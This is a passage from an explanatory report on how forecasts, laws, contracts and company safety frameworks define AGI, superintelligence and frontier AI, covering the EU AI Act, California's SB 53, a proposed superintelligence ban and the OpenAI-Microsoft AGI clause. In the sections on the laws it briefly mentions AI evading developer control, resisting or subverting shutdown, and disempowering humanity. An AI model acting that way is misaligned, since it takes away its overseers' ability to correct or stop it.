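3. Whether one milestone implies the other. If every system that meets definition A must also meet definition B, then B can't arrive later than A.
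4. What date each forecaster gives for the same milestone.

Whether a forecast gives the most likely year, the median or the average can matter a great deal, because AI might arrive much later than expected but can't arrive before today. Suppose someone considers ten dates equally likely: 2027, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2072. Their most likely year is 2027, their median is 2031 and their average is 2037. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the stricter Metaculus question, has shown an expected date in 2036. Metaculus's median is 2030. Some of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, though the two sites also attract different people.

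The rule about implication helps distinguish disputes about words from disputes about AI. LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would almost certainly beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of desk work. LEAP's bar is therefore lower, yet its date is more than 20 years later, so the difference in required ability can't explain the gap.

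Some of the gap comes from LEAP's other conditions, which require the system to be on sale at a limited cost and a majority of the panel to agree that it is AGI. LEAP's experts also answered half a year earlier, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast, and some may have allowed for a deliberate slowdown, which the project assumes won't happen. But these differences would have to add up to about two decades, so it is much more likely that the two groups really disagree about how fast AI will improve.

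Other disagreements are mostly about what the words mean. FutureSearch compares forecasts from several researchers by using a definition that roughly fits all of theirs: most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans. Two people discussing their own forecasts can use the same method.

Suppose Ruth says that AGI will arrive in 2028 and Omar says 2045. Ruth means AI that can do all the research at an AI company, and 2028 is the year she thinks most likely, assuming that governments don't interfere. Omar means machines that can do every job, including plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than people. His 2045 is a median, and he has allowed for some regulation.

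They agree to give medians, to allow for regulation and to date three milestones:

| Milestone | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all the research at an AI company | 2030 | 2030 |
| AI on sale can do 90% of the tasks in every desk job as well as a professional at the 90th percentile | 2032 | 2033 |
| Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2044 | 2045 |

The gap between their forecasts has shrunk from 17 years to one at most. Two of those years came from Ruth's choice of number and her assumption about governments, and nearly all the rest came from the difference between a research laboratory's work and a plumber's. If Omar had still said 2045 for desk jobs, they would have found a real disagreement about AI, and could have looked for an earlier milestone on which their predictions differ.

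## Writing the term into a law or an official order

The definition of a term in a law determines which systems the law covers and whom the state can punish. A company that misreads the term may not be able to start again, as Ruth and Omar did when they found that they meant different things by "AGI". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that if legislators leave a term undefined, courts in many countries give it its ordinary meaning. A judge could therefore read "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" differently from the experts who advised on the law.

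### Six criteria for a legal definition

According to the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose work Maas summarises, a good legal definition of AI has to meet six criteria. They apply equally well to "advanced AI". Suppose legislators want developers to run safety tests on any AI that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their definition should be:

- **Not overinclusive.** "Any AI system" would force the makers of spam filters to test them for skill in virology.
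- **Not underinclusive.** "Any chatbot" would leave out a specialised program that designs viruses but can't hold a conversation.
- **Precise.** "Highly capable AI" gives a company no way to tell whether the law covers its model.
- **Understandable.** Ten pages of technical conditions might be exact, but judges and managers have to be able to follow them.
- **Practicable.** "Any AI that will contribute to an attack" is clear enough, but nobody can apply it until after the attack.
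- **Flexible.** A definition that names the usual design of today's language models would stop working when developers changed the design.

Meeting all six at once is hard. A number is precise but has to be updated as the technology changes. Using a word such as "dangerous" avoids the updating, but people disagree about what the word covers.

Maas adds that a definition should let developers tell whether the law covers a model before they release it, and ideally before they build it. Training compute works well for this because companies have to plan and pay for it in advance. Abilities work poorly, since even the developer doesn't know exactly what a model can do until after training it.

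### How definitions go out of date

Legislators often regulate a proxy because they can't measure what they care about. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where regulating the proxy doesn't serve the law's purpose, either because legislators misunderstood the technology or because it changed.

In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" to keep adversaries from getting the computing power they needed. The initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second was precise, and a manufacturer could calculate the figure for any machine it sold. But computers were improving quickly. If speed doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's Law, it rises about a hundredfold in ten years. An ordinary machine that ran at 2 million operations per second at the start of the decade would have a successor above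 the threshold by the end.

Officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, or about once every 20 months, nearly as often as computers doubled in speed. Even so, the controls became less and less effective at denying adversaries computing power. Maas adds that they may have harmed national security by holding back the American technology industry.

Officials could have tied the threshold to the state of the art, for example by controlling only the 500 fastest computers in the world. They would never have had to revise such a threshold, but a computer would have dropped off the list once enough faster ones existed, even though it was still just as useful for designing weapons. A fixed threshold makes sense if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If the aim is to stay ahead of rivals, it makes sense for the threshold to move. Writers of AI laws face the same choice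 when they define "frontier AI".

A definition can also leave a loophole from the start. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space on a path that didn't technically count as an orbit. Similarly, an AI company could stop training a model just below a compute threshold and look for other ways to improve it.

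### Training compute in European and Californian law

Two major AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safeguards. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 law better known as SB 53, sets it at 10^26.

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is just above the European threshold. The same model would have to train on about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

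The AI Act treats compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. The law's strictest duties for general-purpose AI, such as testing models for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since this is hard to judge, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

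The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and reach, among other things. For example, it presumes a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a new law.

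SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Because compute is part of the definition, developers can't get a model above the threshold exempted by showing that it is harmless, and officials can't extend the definition to a dangerous model below it.

SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold. A frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet would fall below this threshold, however capable its models were.

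The law mentions dangerous abilities only to specify which catastrophes companies have to plan for. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, or evading its developer's control, in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model that could cause such a catastrophe is not a "frontier model" if its developer trained it with too little compute.

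This problem has already arisen. In his December 2026 post on perplexity, Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. A model can therefore be one of the best in the world without meeting California's legal definition of a "frontier model".

| Operations used in training | Under the AI Act | Under SB 53 |
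|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission can designate the model | Not a frontier model |
| 3 × 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | Frontier model |

SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and some of the law's duties apply to it as a company. But it has to publish the law's transparency report before releasing a model only if that model is above the threshold. Kaplan's statement is less of a problem for the AI Act, because a model below 10^26 operations may still be well above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

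Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Suppose the compute needed to produce the same abilities falls to a third of its previous level each year. Abilities that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1). If the compute needed fell to a sixth each year, the same drop would take about 15 months.

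This makes a compute threshold harder to maintain than the old export threshold, which officials only had to raise as computers got faster. Officials would have to lower a compute threshold every year to keep covering the same AI abilities. But if leading companies also spend more on training each year, officials would have to raise it to keep covering only the leading models, so a single threshold couldn't serve both purposes.

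The effect of a compute threshold also depends on what counts as training compute. Both laws count fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the threshold just by moving work to a later stage. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, also include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. That compute matters because a small model can learn a great deal from a larger model's answers. Neither law counts the compute a model uses after training to work on a user's problem, although models often do better with more of it.

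Regulators also depend on companies for the figures. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on those estimates could wrongly conclude that a law covered a model.

Training compute is still useful as a first filter. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and the threshold spares universities and small companies from rules meant for developers with large budgets. The European law uses it more sensibly than California's SB 53 does, because officials can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

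Legislators could also regulate companies by their total spending on AI research or the total compute they use. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can use enormous amounts of it on experiments without any single model passing 10^26 operations. However, a rule about spending wouldn't cover a small company that had found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

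### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 two members of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed a law that defines AI systems by their abilities instead. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of "advanced AI" until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give two ways for a system to count as superintelligence:

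- Its capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it so that they would.
- It can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

Most people would call the system in the first definition AGI, not superintelligence, because it only has to match humans. The definition may even demand less than Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, which requires a system to match humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A jagged system could match people in law, medicine, programming, mathematics and translation, which is surely a broad range, and still do worse than them at most other tasks.

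The definition doesn't specify which humans it means either. If it means average adults, the leading chatbots of 2026 probably qualify already, but if it means the best experts in each field, they may not. The choice matters because the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

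The sponsors have not always described the ban in the same way. Three weeks before they unveiled the bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that the bill would ban systems that "surpass human intelligence". On the day of the unveiling, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it covered a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A system exactly as capable as a person would be legal under these descriptions but illegal under the summary.

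The press release also listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands as banned. In the summary, the agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability. A company whose model resisted shutdown would need to know whether it had to repair the model or destroy it.

The bill's low bar may be deliberate. Sanders told Cappelletti that he feared a superintelligence "could act independently of human control" once it became smarter than people. If human-level AI could quickly improve itself, a ban that began well above human level might come too late. This is a reasonable argument for banning AGI, but people who support the bill because of its title may not realise that it would ban AGI.

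The part about modification closes a loophole. Without it, a company could build a superintelligence, train it to refuse difficult requests and argue that the system doesn't exhibit the forbidden capabilities. But "easily" could mean an afternoon's work by a student or a month's work by a leading laboratory, and users can modify a model with public weights in ways its developer never considered.

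The definition based on disempowerment works much like the term "takeover-capable AI". It could cover a system that is very bad at most jobs but extremely good at hacking and strategy. Testing whether a system meets the definition is very hard, because testers can't let it try to overthrow a government and would have to infer whether it could from its performance at smaller tasks. "Undermining" a government is much vaguer than overthrowing one, and someone might apply the word to a system that is merely good at producing propaganda.

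"Advanced AI" is even less clear. The bill would pause its development, but Sanders and Casar don't define the term in their summary. Cappelletti says the pause would cover "the most advanced AI systems", which suggests a comparison with other models, but doesn't say how many of the best models it would include.

The broad definition of superintelligence also leaves hardly anything in the separate category of advanced AI to pause. If a system is a superintelligence once it matches ordinary people across a broad range of tasks, the most advanced models are already illegal. The pause makes sense only if "superintelligence" means something well beyond the leading models.

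Vague wording is especially risky in a law with prison penalties, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, so its sponsors probably have time to improve the wording.

### Loose terms in orders to officials

Other federal texts use loose terms where less is at stake. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include studying technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee can do useful work even if its members disagree about what AGI is, because they face no criminal penalty for studying a technology that turns out to be irrelevant.

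The same is true of some uses of "advanced AI". President Donald Trump's June 2026 executive order has the phrase in its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). One section, on preparing American systems for advanced AI, gives a government committee 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. Officials can start strengthening their defences without deciding exactly which models are advanced. If the order had required every developer of "advanced AI" to obtain a licence, officials would have needed a definition before they could enforce it.

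### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 22 September 2026, Trump announced that the government would start calling all AI "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence the next day. Trump signed the executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a week after his announcement.

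Under the order, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes another clause, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". The order sets no deadline for the change and doesn't require agencies to rewrite documents they have already issued.

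The White House says it chose the new name because today's systems far exceed what people imagined when "artificial intelligence" first came into use. That account of the history is doubtful, because McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured in the 1955 proposal that introduced the term that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Trump's own explanation was "It's not artificial, it's super," as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

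The order renames artificial intelligence but keeps its existing legal definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. The definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. These systems perceive their environment, turn what they perceive into models and use the models to work out options. A film recommender or a spam filter could qualify, in which case officials following the order would have to call it a Super Intelligence.

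Toner prefers the word "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, but in federal documents it now also covers systems much less capable than today's chatbots. The White House uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, whereas Sanders and Casar, two members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence, mean AI that at least matches people across a broad range of tasks. Someone who reads that the government is promoting what they want to ban could think the two sides disagree about the same technology.

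The order also gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative wording. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the proposal had to cover a federal definition of "super intelligence", possible changes to references to AI in existing laws, and any further executive action that might be needed.

No proposed definition seems to have become public by early December, though one may exist, since Kratsios only had to send it to the President. Giella's report of 6 December still gave the borrowed definition. Even a published proposal would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

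Kratsios had two main options. He could propose renaming AI throughout federal law, which would keep the laws' scope but make their wording misleading. He could instead propose a narrower definition that covers only very capable systems, which would be closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. But by then agencies would have published months of documents that use "SI" for all AI, so readers would have to check a document's date to know what it covered.

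Organisations have to deal with two vocabularies. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects the new term to appear in guidance, procurement documents and invitations to bid for government work. State laws, industry standards and existing contracts still say "AI". If a federal form asked for a list of "SI systems", a supplier that knew only the usual meaning of the term would write "none", even if it had chatbots and spam filters that the order counts as SI.

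California rejected the new name immediately. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that keeps state agencies using "artificial intelligence", whatever term the federal government uses. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the order as "declaring the obvious". The order keeps state documents consistent with state laws such as SB 53, but companies in California now have to use one term with the state and may need another with the federal government.

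Federal agencies switched gradually. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI.gov website. By 29 October the page was titled "SI.gov" and no longer contained "AI". The White House fact sheet also applied the new name to the previous administration's policies, calling them "SI policies", but left the title of "America's AI Action Plan" unchanged.

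Giella found that by December officials were mostly complying but still mixed the two terms. A State Department page called a supply-chain initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times later on the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, and six of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Some of this mixing is hard to avoid because projects keep their names when the government changes its terms.

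Members of Congress don't have to follow the order. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". If he is right, a law and the agency that enforces it could use "SI" for very different sets of systems.

### How the definitions score

The scores below rate the definition in each text against Schuett's criteria. The score for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is based on the sponsors' summary, and the score for the "Super Intelligence" order is based on the assumption that a definition should fit the term it defines.

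| Criterion | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | SB 53 (frontier model) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Super Intelligence" order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive | Mostly: developers can contest the presumption | Partly: a harmless model above 10^26 still counts | No: may cover today's chatbots | No: covers spam filters |
| Not underinclusive | Mostly: the Commission can add models | No: misses most Claude models of 2026 | Mostly: covers general systems and some narrow ones | Yes: covers nearly all AI |
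| Precise | Partly: the number is exact, but designation needs judgment | Yes | No: "broad range" and "easily" are unclear | Partly: as precise as the old definition of AI |
| Understandable | Partly: the rules are complicated | Partly: the number is clear, but the name misleads | Partly: plain words under a misleading name | No: the name suggests something else |
| Practicable | Mostly: companies know their compute | Yes | No: hard to test, especially for disempowerment | Mostly: agencies already use the definition |
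| Flexible | Yes: the Commission can change the threshold | Partly: yearly review, but legislators must act | Mostly: doesn't depend on how a system works | Partly: broad, but only Congress can change it |

These scores shouldn't be added up, because each criterion matters more in some laws than in others. SB 53 does well on precision and practicability, but so did the export threshold of 195 million operations per second. In a law meant to prevent catastrophes, missing some of the most capable models is a more serious fault than an unclear name. Precision matters more in a law that carries prison sentences than in an order about terminology.

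Legislators could improve on all four texts by using compute to determine which systems are tested and measured ability to determine which duties apply. The law could require developers to submit any system above a low compute threshold for testing, and let officials add other models. For example, Sanders and Casar could define superintelligence as a system that outperforms the best human experts on at least 90% of a secret set of long tasks in research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Their proposed agency would run the tests and update the tasks every year.

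Such a definition would tell companies much more clearly what the law forbids. But a test of finished models would detect a superintelligence only after someone had built it, and the law is meant to prevent anyone from building one. The agency would therefore have to test models at intervals during training and order developers to stop at a lower score, perhaps 60%. It would also need evidence that a model can't jump from below 60% to above 90% between two tests.

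## Writing the term into a contract or a company commitment

Companies can attach legal consequences to a term by contract, without legislation. From 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement that the arrival of AGI would end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. They reportedly changed the test for AGI in 2023, changed who applied it in 2025, and appear to have dropped it in 2026.

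### The 2019 contract

OpenAI first defined AGI for a mission statement rather than a contract. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and said it would also consider this mission fulfilled if its work helped others build such AGI. The charter's definition is precise enough for that purpose, because nobody loses money if two readers interpret it differently.

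In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power and announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms wouldn't cover an AGI system. VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI, its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would determine when the company had attained AGI.

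The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the companies defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". The change apparently meant that a single system had to meet the standard, whereas under the charter a collection of programs might together count as AGI if each one mastered a different occupation.

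The word "most" would have been harder to settle. Suppose that desk jobs make up 40% of all working hours but earn 55% of all wages, and that a new model outperforms everyone at desk jobs but can't do anything else. The model does most economically valuable work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. Microsoft's lawyers would have argued for hours and OpenAI's for wages, and both readings are reasonable.

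OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, because its board could withhold a valuable model from Microsoft by declaring the model to be AGI. Microsoft therefore had to trust the directors or be ready to sue them.

### The $100 billion test

In 2023 the two companies reportedly added a financial condition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report of this by The Information, which was based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the condition as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to outperform people at most valuable work and also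 be able to earn the money.

The court papers suggest where a figure of that size came from. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial dossier on the case, lists the most that Microsoft could receive for each of its main investments:

| Investment | Maximum return |
|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2019 | $20 billion |
| $2 billion in 2021 | $12 billion |
| $10 billion in 2023 | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 |

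These add up to $92 billion before any increase. If the AGI test followed these limits, it would have become harder to meet every year for reasons unrelated to AI. After five increases of 20%, the $60 billion would have grown to about $149 billion, and Microsoft's total to about $181 billion.

Profit is a poor proxy for ability, although a sum of money looks more precise than "most economically valuable work" and made an early declaration of AGI harder to justify. A chatbot that earned enough from advertising could meet the financial condition without being able to do anyone's job, while a system that outperformed every human worker would fail it if OpenAI sold access at cost. OpenAI could also have changed when the condition was met by raising its prices or postponing a data centre.

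The words "the ability to generate" are also a problem because they don't require OpenAI to have earned anything. OpenAI was losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Yet Altman believed the company was close to being able to declare AGI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Futurism summarises. These facts are consistent only if a forecast of future profits could meet the condition. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which stood to lose its access to OpenAI's technology, was sceptical that anyone would reach AGI.

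### The expert panel

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could still decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this prematurely. In response, the companies agreed on 28 October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI's reorganised business.

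The companies also made less depend on the answer. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. Three other arrangements still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's position as the only cloud service through which developers could reach OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
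- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it had nothing to verify unless OpenAI made a declaration. That probably mattered little while OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI, since verification would have ended its payments, but it would have mattered if OpenAI had wanted to avoid a declaration, for example because it feared one would bring stricter regulation.

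A more basic fault was that outsiders did not know what the panel would look for. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes the companies for publishing no clear definition, criteria or names. Even careful readers could get OpenAI's public definition wrong. Fortune described it as AI that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human". That is easier to meet than the charter's definition, because it leaves out physical work and requires only matching humans, not outperforming them. A panel that applied Fortune's version could have verified AGI years before one that applied the charter's.

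The Decoder also finds the clause at odds with OpenAI's own view of progress. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive as a sudden event and saw "the first AGI" as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, but its contract still treated AGI as a single threshold. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since the law often sets thresholds within gradual changes, such as the age of majority. But a court has to be able to determine when a threshold has been crossed, as it can from a date of birth, and "AGI" had no comparably clear marker.

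One part of the agreement used a measurable quantity. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI had been reached, Microsoft had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies said only that these limits were much larger than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025.

### The terms in force in December 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in the company. To reassure everyone about their older partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same". The statement didn't include the definition, so readers still couldn't tell whether the $100 billion condition applied.

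Two months later the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same announcement on 27 April, and its terms are the latest that the companies have announced:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they normally reach Azure first.
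- Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI.
- OpenAI continues to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. They are clearly right about the payments, the product licence and Azure's exclusivity, none of which now depends on AGI. It is less certain that they are right about the research methods, because under the October agreement Microsoft could lose its rights to them before 2030 if the panel verified AGI, and the companies haven't said publicly whether that still holds.

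An accountant can now answer the question that once needed a panel of experts, at least for the payments. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap on them at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. The companies can still disagree about what counts as revenue, but courts have settled such disputes for centuries.

| Version | What triggered the change in rights | Who decided | How it could go wrong |
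|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | "Most" has several meanings, and OpenAI gained from declaring early |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | Profit depends on prices and spending, and ability to earn it is a forecast |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | OpenAI, then the panel | No public criteria, and no verification unless OpenAI makes a declaration |
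| April 2026 | A date, or for the payments a date or a cap | Nobody needs to judge any AI system | Disputes about revenue, and possibly about research methods |

*Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, by Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, reported that Amazon's investment could depend on an AGI clause of its own. According to GeekWire, Amazon paid $15 billion first and had to invest the other $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached a milestone that the companies redacted from the published filing. Altman indicated that the milestone wasn't AGI, saying "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Amazon had invested the full amount by the end of July, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. That doesn't prove that OpenAI had reached the milestone, because Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time.

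### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies also make promises that depend on what their models can do. In a safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities and commits to particular safeguards once a model has them. Such a framework doesn't need the word "AGI", because each capability threshold concerns one ability.

In 2025 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so anyone who relies on a threshold should check the date of the version. The 2025 wordings are still a useful comparison, since three companies with the same worry chose three different things to measure:

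| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | AI has been used to speed up AI progress substantially compared with past rates |
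| Higher threshold | AI causes two years' worth of progress in one year, by the average pace of 2018–2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Evidence | Tests, attempts to bring out a model's full ability, and forecasts | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Tests meant to give early warning |
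| Who judges | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

A model can pass one company's lower threshold and fail another's. For example, a model might make every researcher much more productive but get stuck every few hours and need help. It would pass OpenAI's threshold, which is about assistance, and fail Anthropic's, which requires the model to do a junior researcher's whole job. It would pass Google DeepMind's only if the extra productivity had already led to faster progress, which makes that threshold the easiest to confirm but the least useful as a warning.

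The higher thresholds also differ in size. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in how efficiently developers use it, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Its 2025 threshold, two years of growth in one, would therefore be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. That is twice the earlier pace, whereas OpenAI's threshold, the same progress in a fifth of the time, is five times. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. If that estimate held on the measure in Anthropic's policy, the company would be around its own threshold and far below OpenAI's.

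In all three frameworks, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the model has passed the threshold. OpenAI had the same conflict of interest under the 2019 contract, but Microsoft had a reason to object and lawyers who could press the objection. The public doesn't have the test results and, in most places, has no contract to enforce. A company can also loosen its commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

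A shared limit would make that harder. Constantin reports that the limits Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would have the companies agree to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

### When a company can't tell

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had passed a capability threshold. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out this ability in every earlier model. It could not rule it out in Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model had it either.

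Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had passed and released it with the stricter set of safeguards. These included filters to detect dangerous conversations about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Two months later, OpenAI similarly applied the safeguards for its "High" level to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

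This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, and it was a fairly small burden on the companies because they could still sell the models. The rule would be much harder to follow at a threshold where a company had to stop development whenever it couldn't rule out a danger, because the company would have a strong reason to find a test that ruled it out.

The difficulty also grows as models improve, because once a model passes the available tests, the company has to rely on harder tests, experts' opinions or its own staff. Employees may know better than anyone whether a model could replace a junior colleague, but they also tend to own shares in the company, so they may have a financial interest in the answer.

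### The White House accord

Voluntary commitments can also use terms that don't specify a level of capability. In September 2026, AI companies made a set of such commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's title sets no minimum level, because an executive order issued the same day uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.

The wording of each commitment therefore has to set the scope of such an accord. A company with hundreds of spam filters and recommenders could not reasonably promise to "test our Super Intelligence systems for dangerous abilities", but it could manage to "test any model that matches or exceeds our best released model", whatever the accord is called.

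### How to draft a clause

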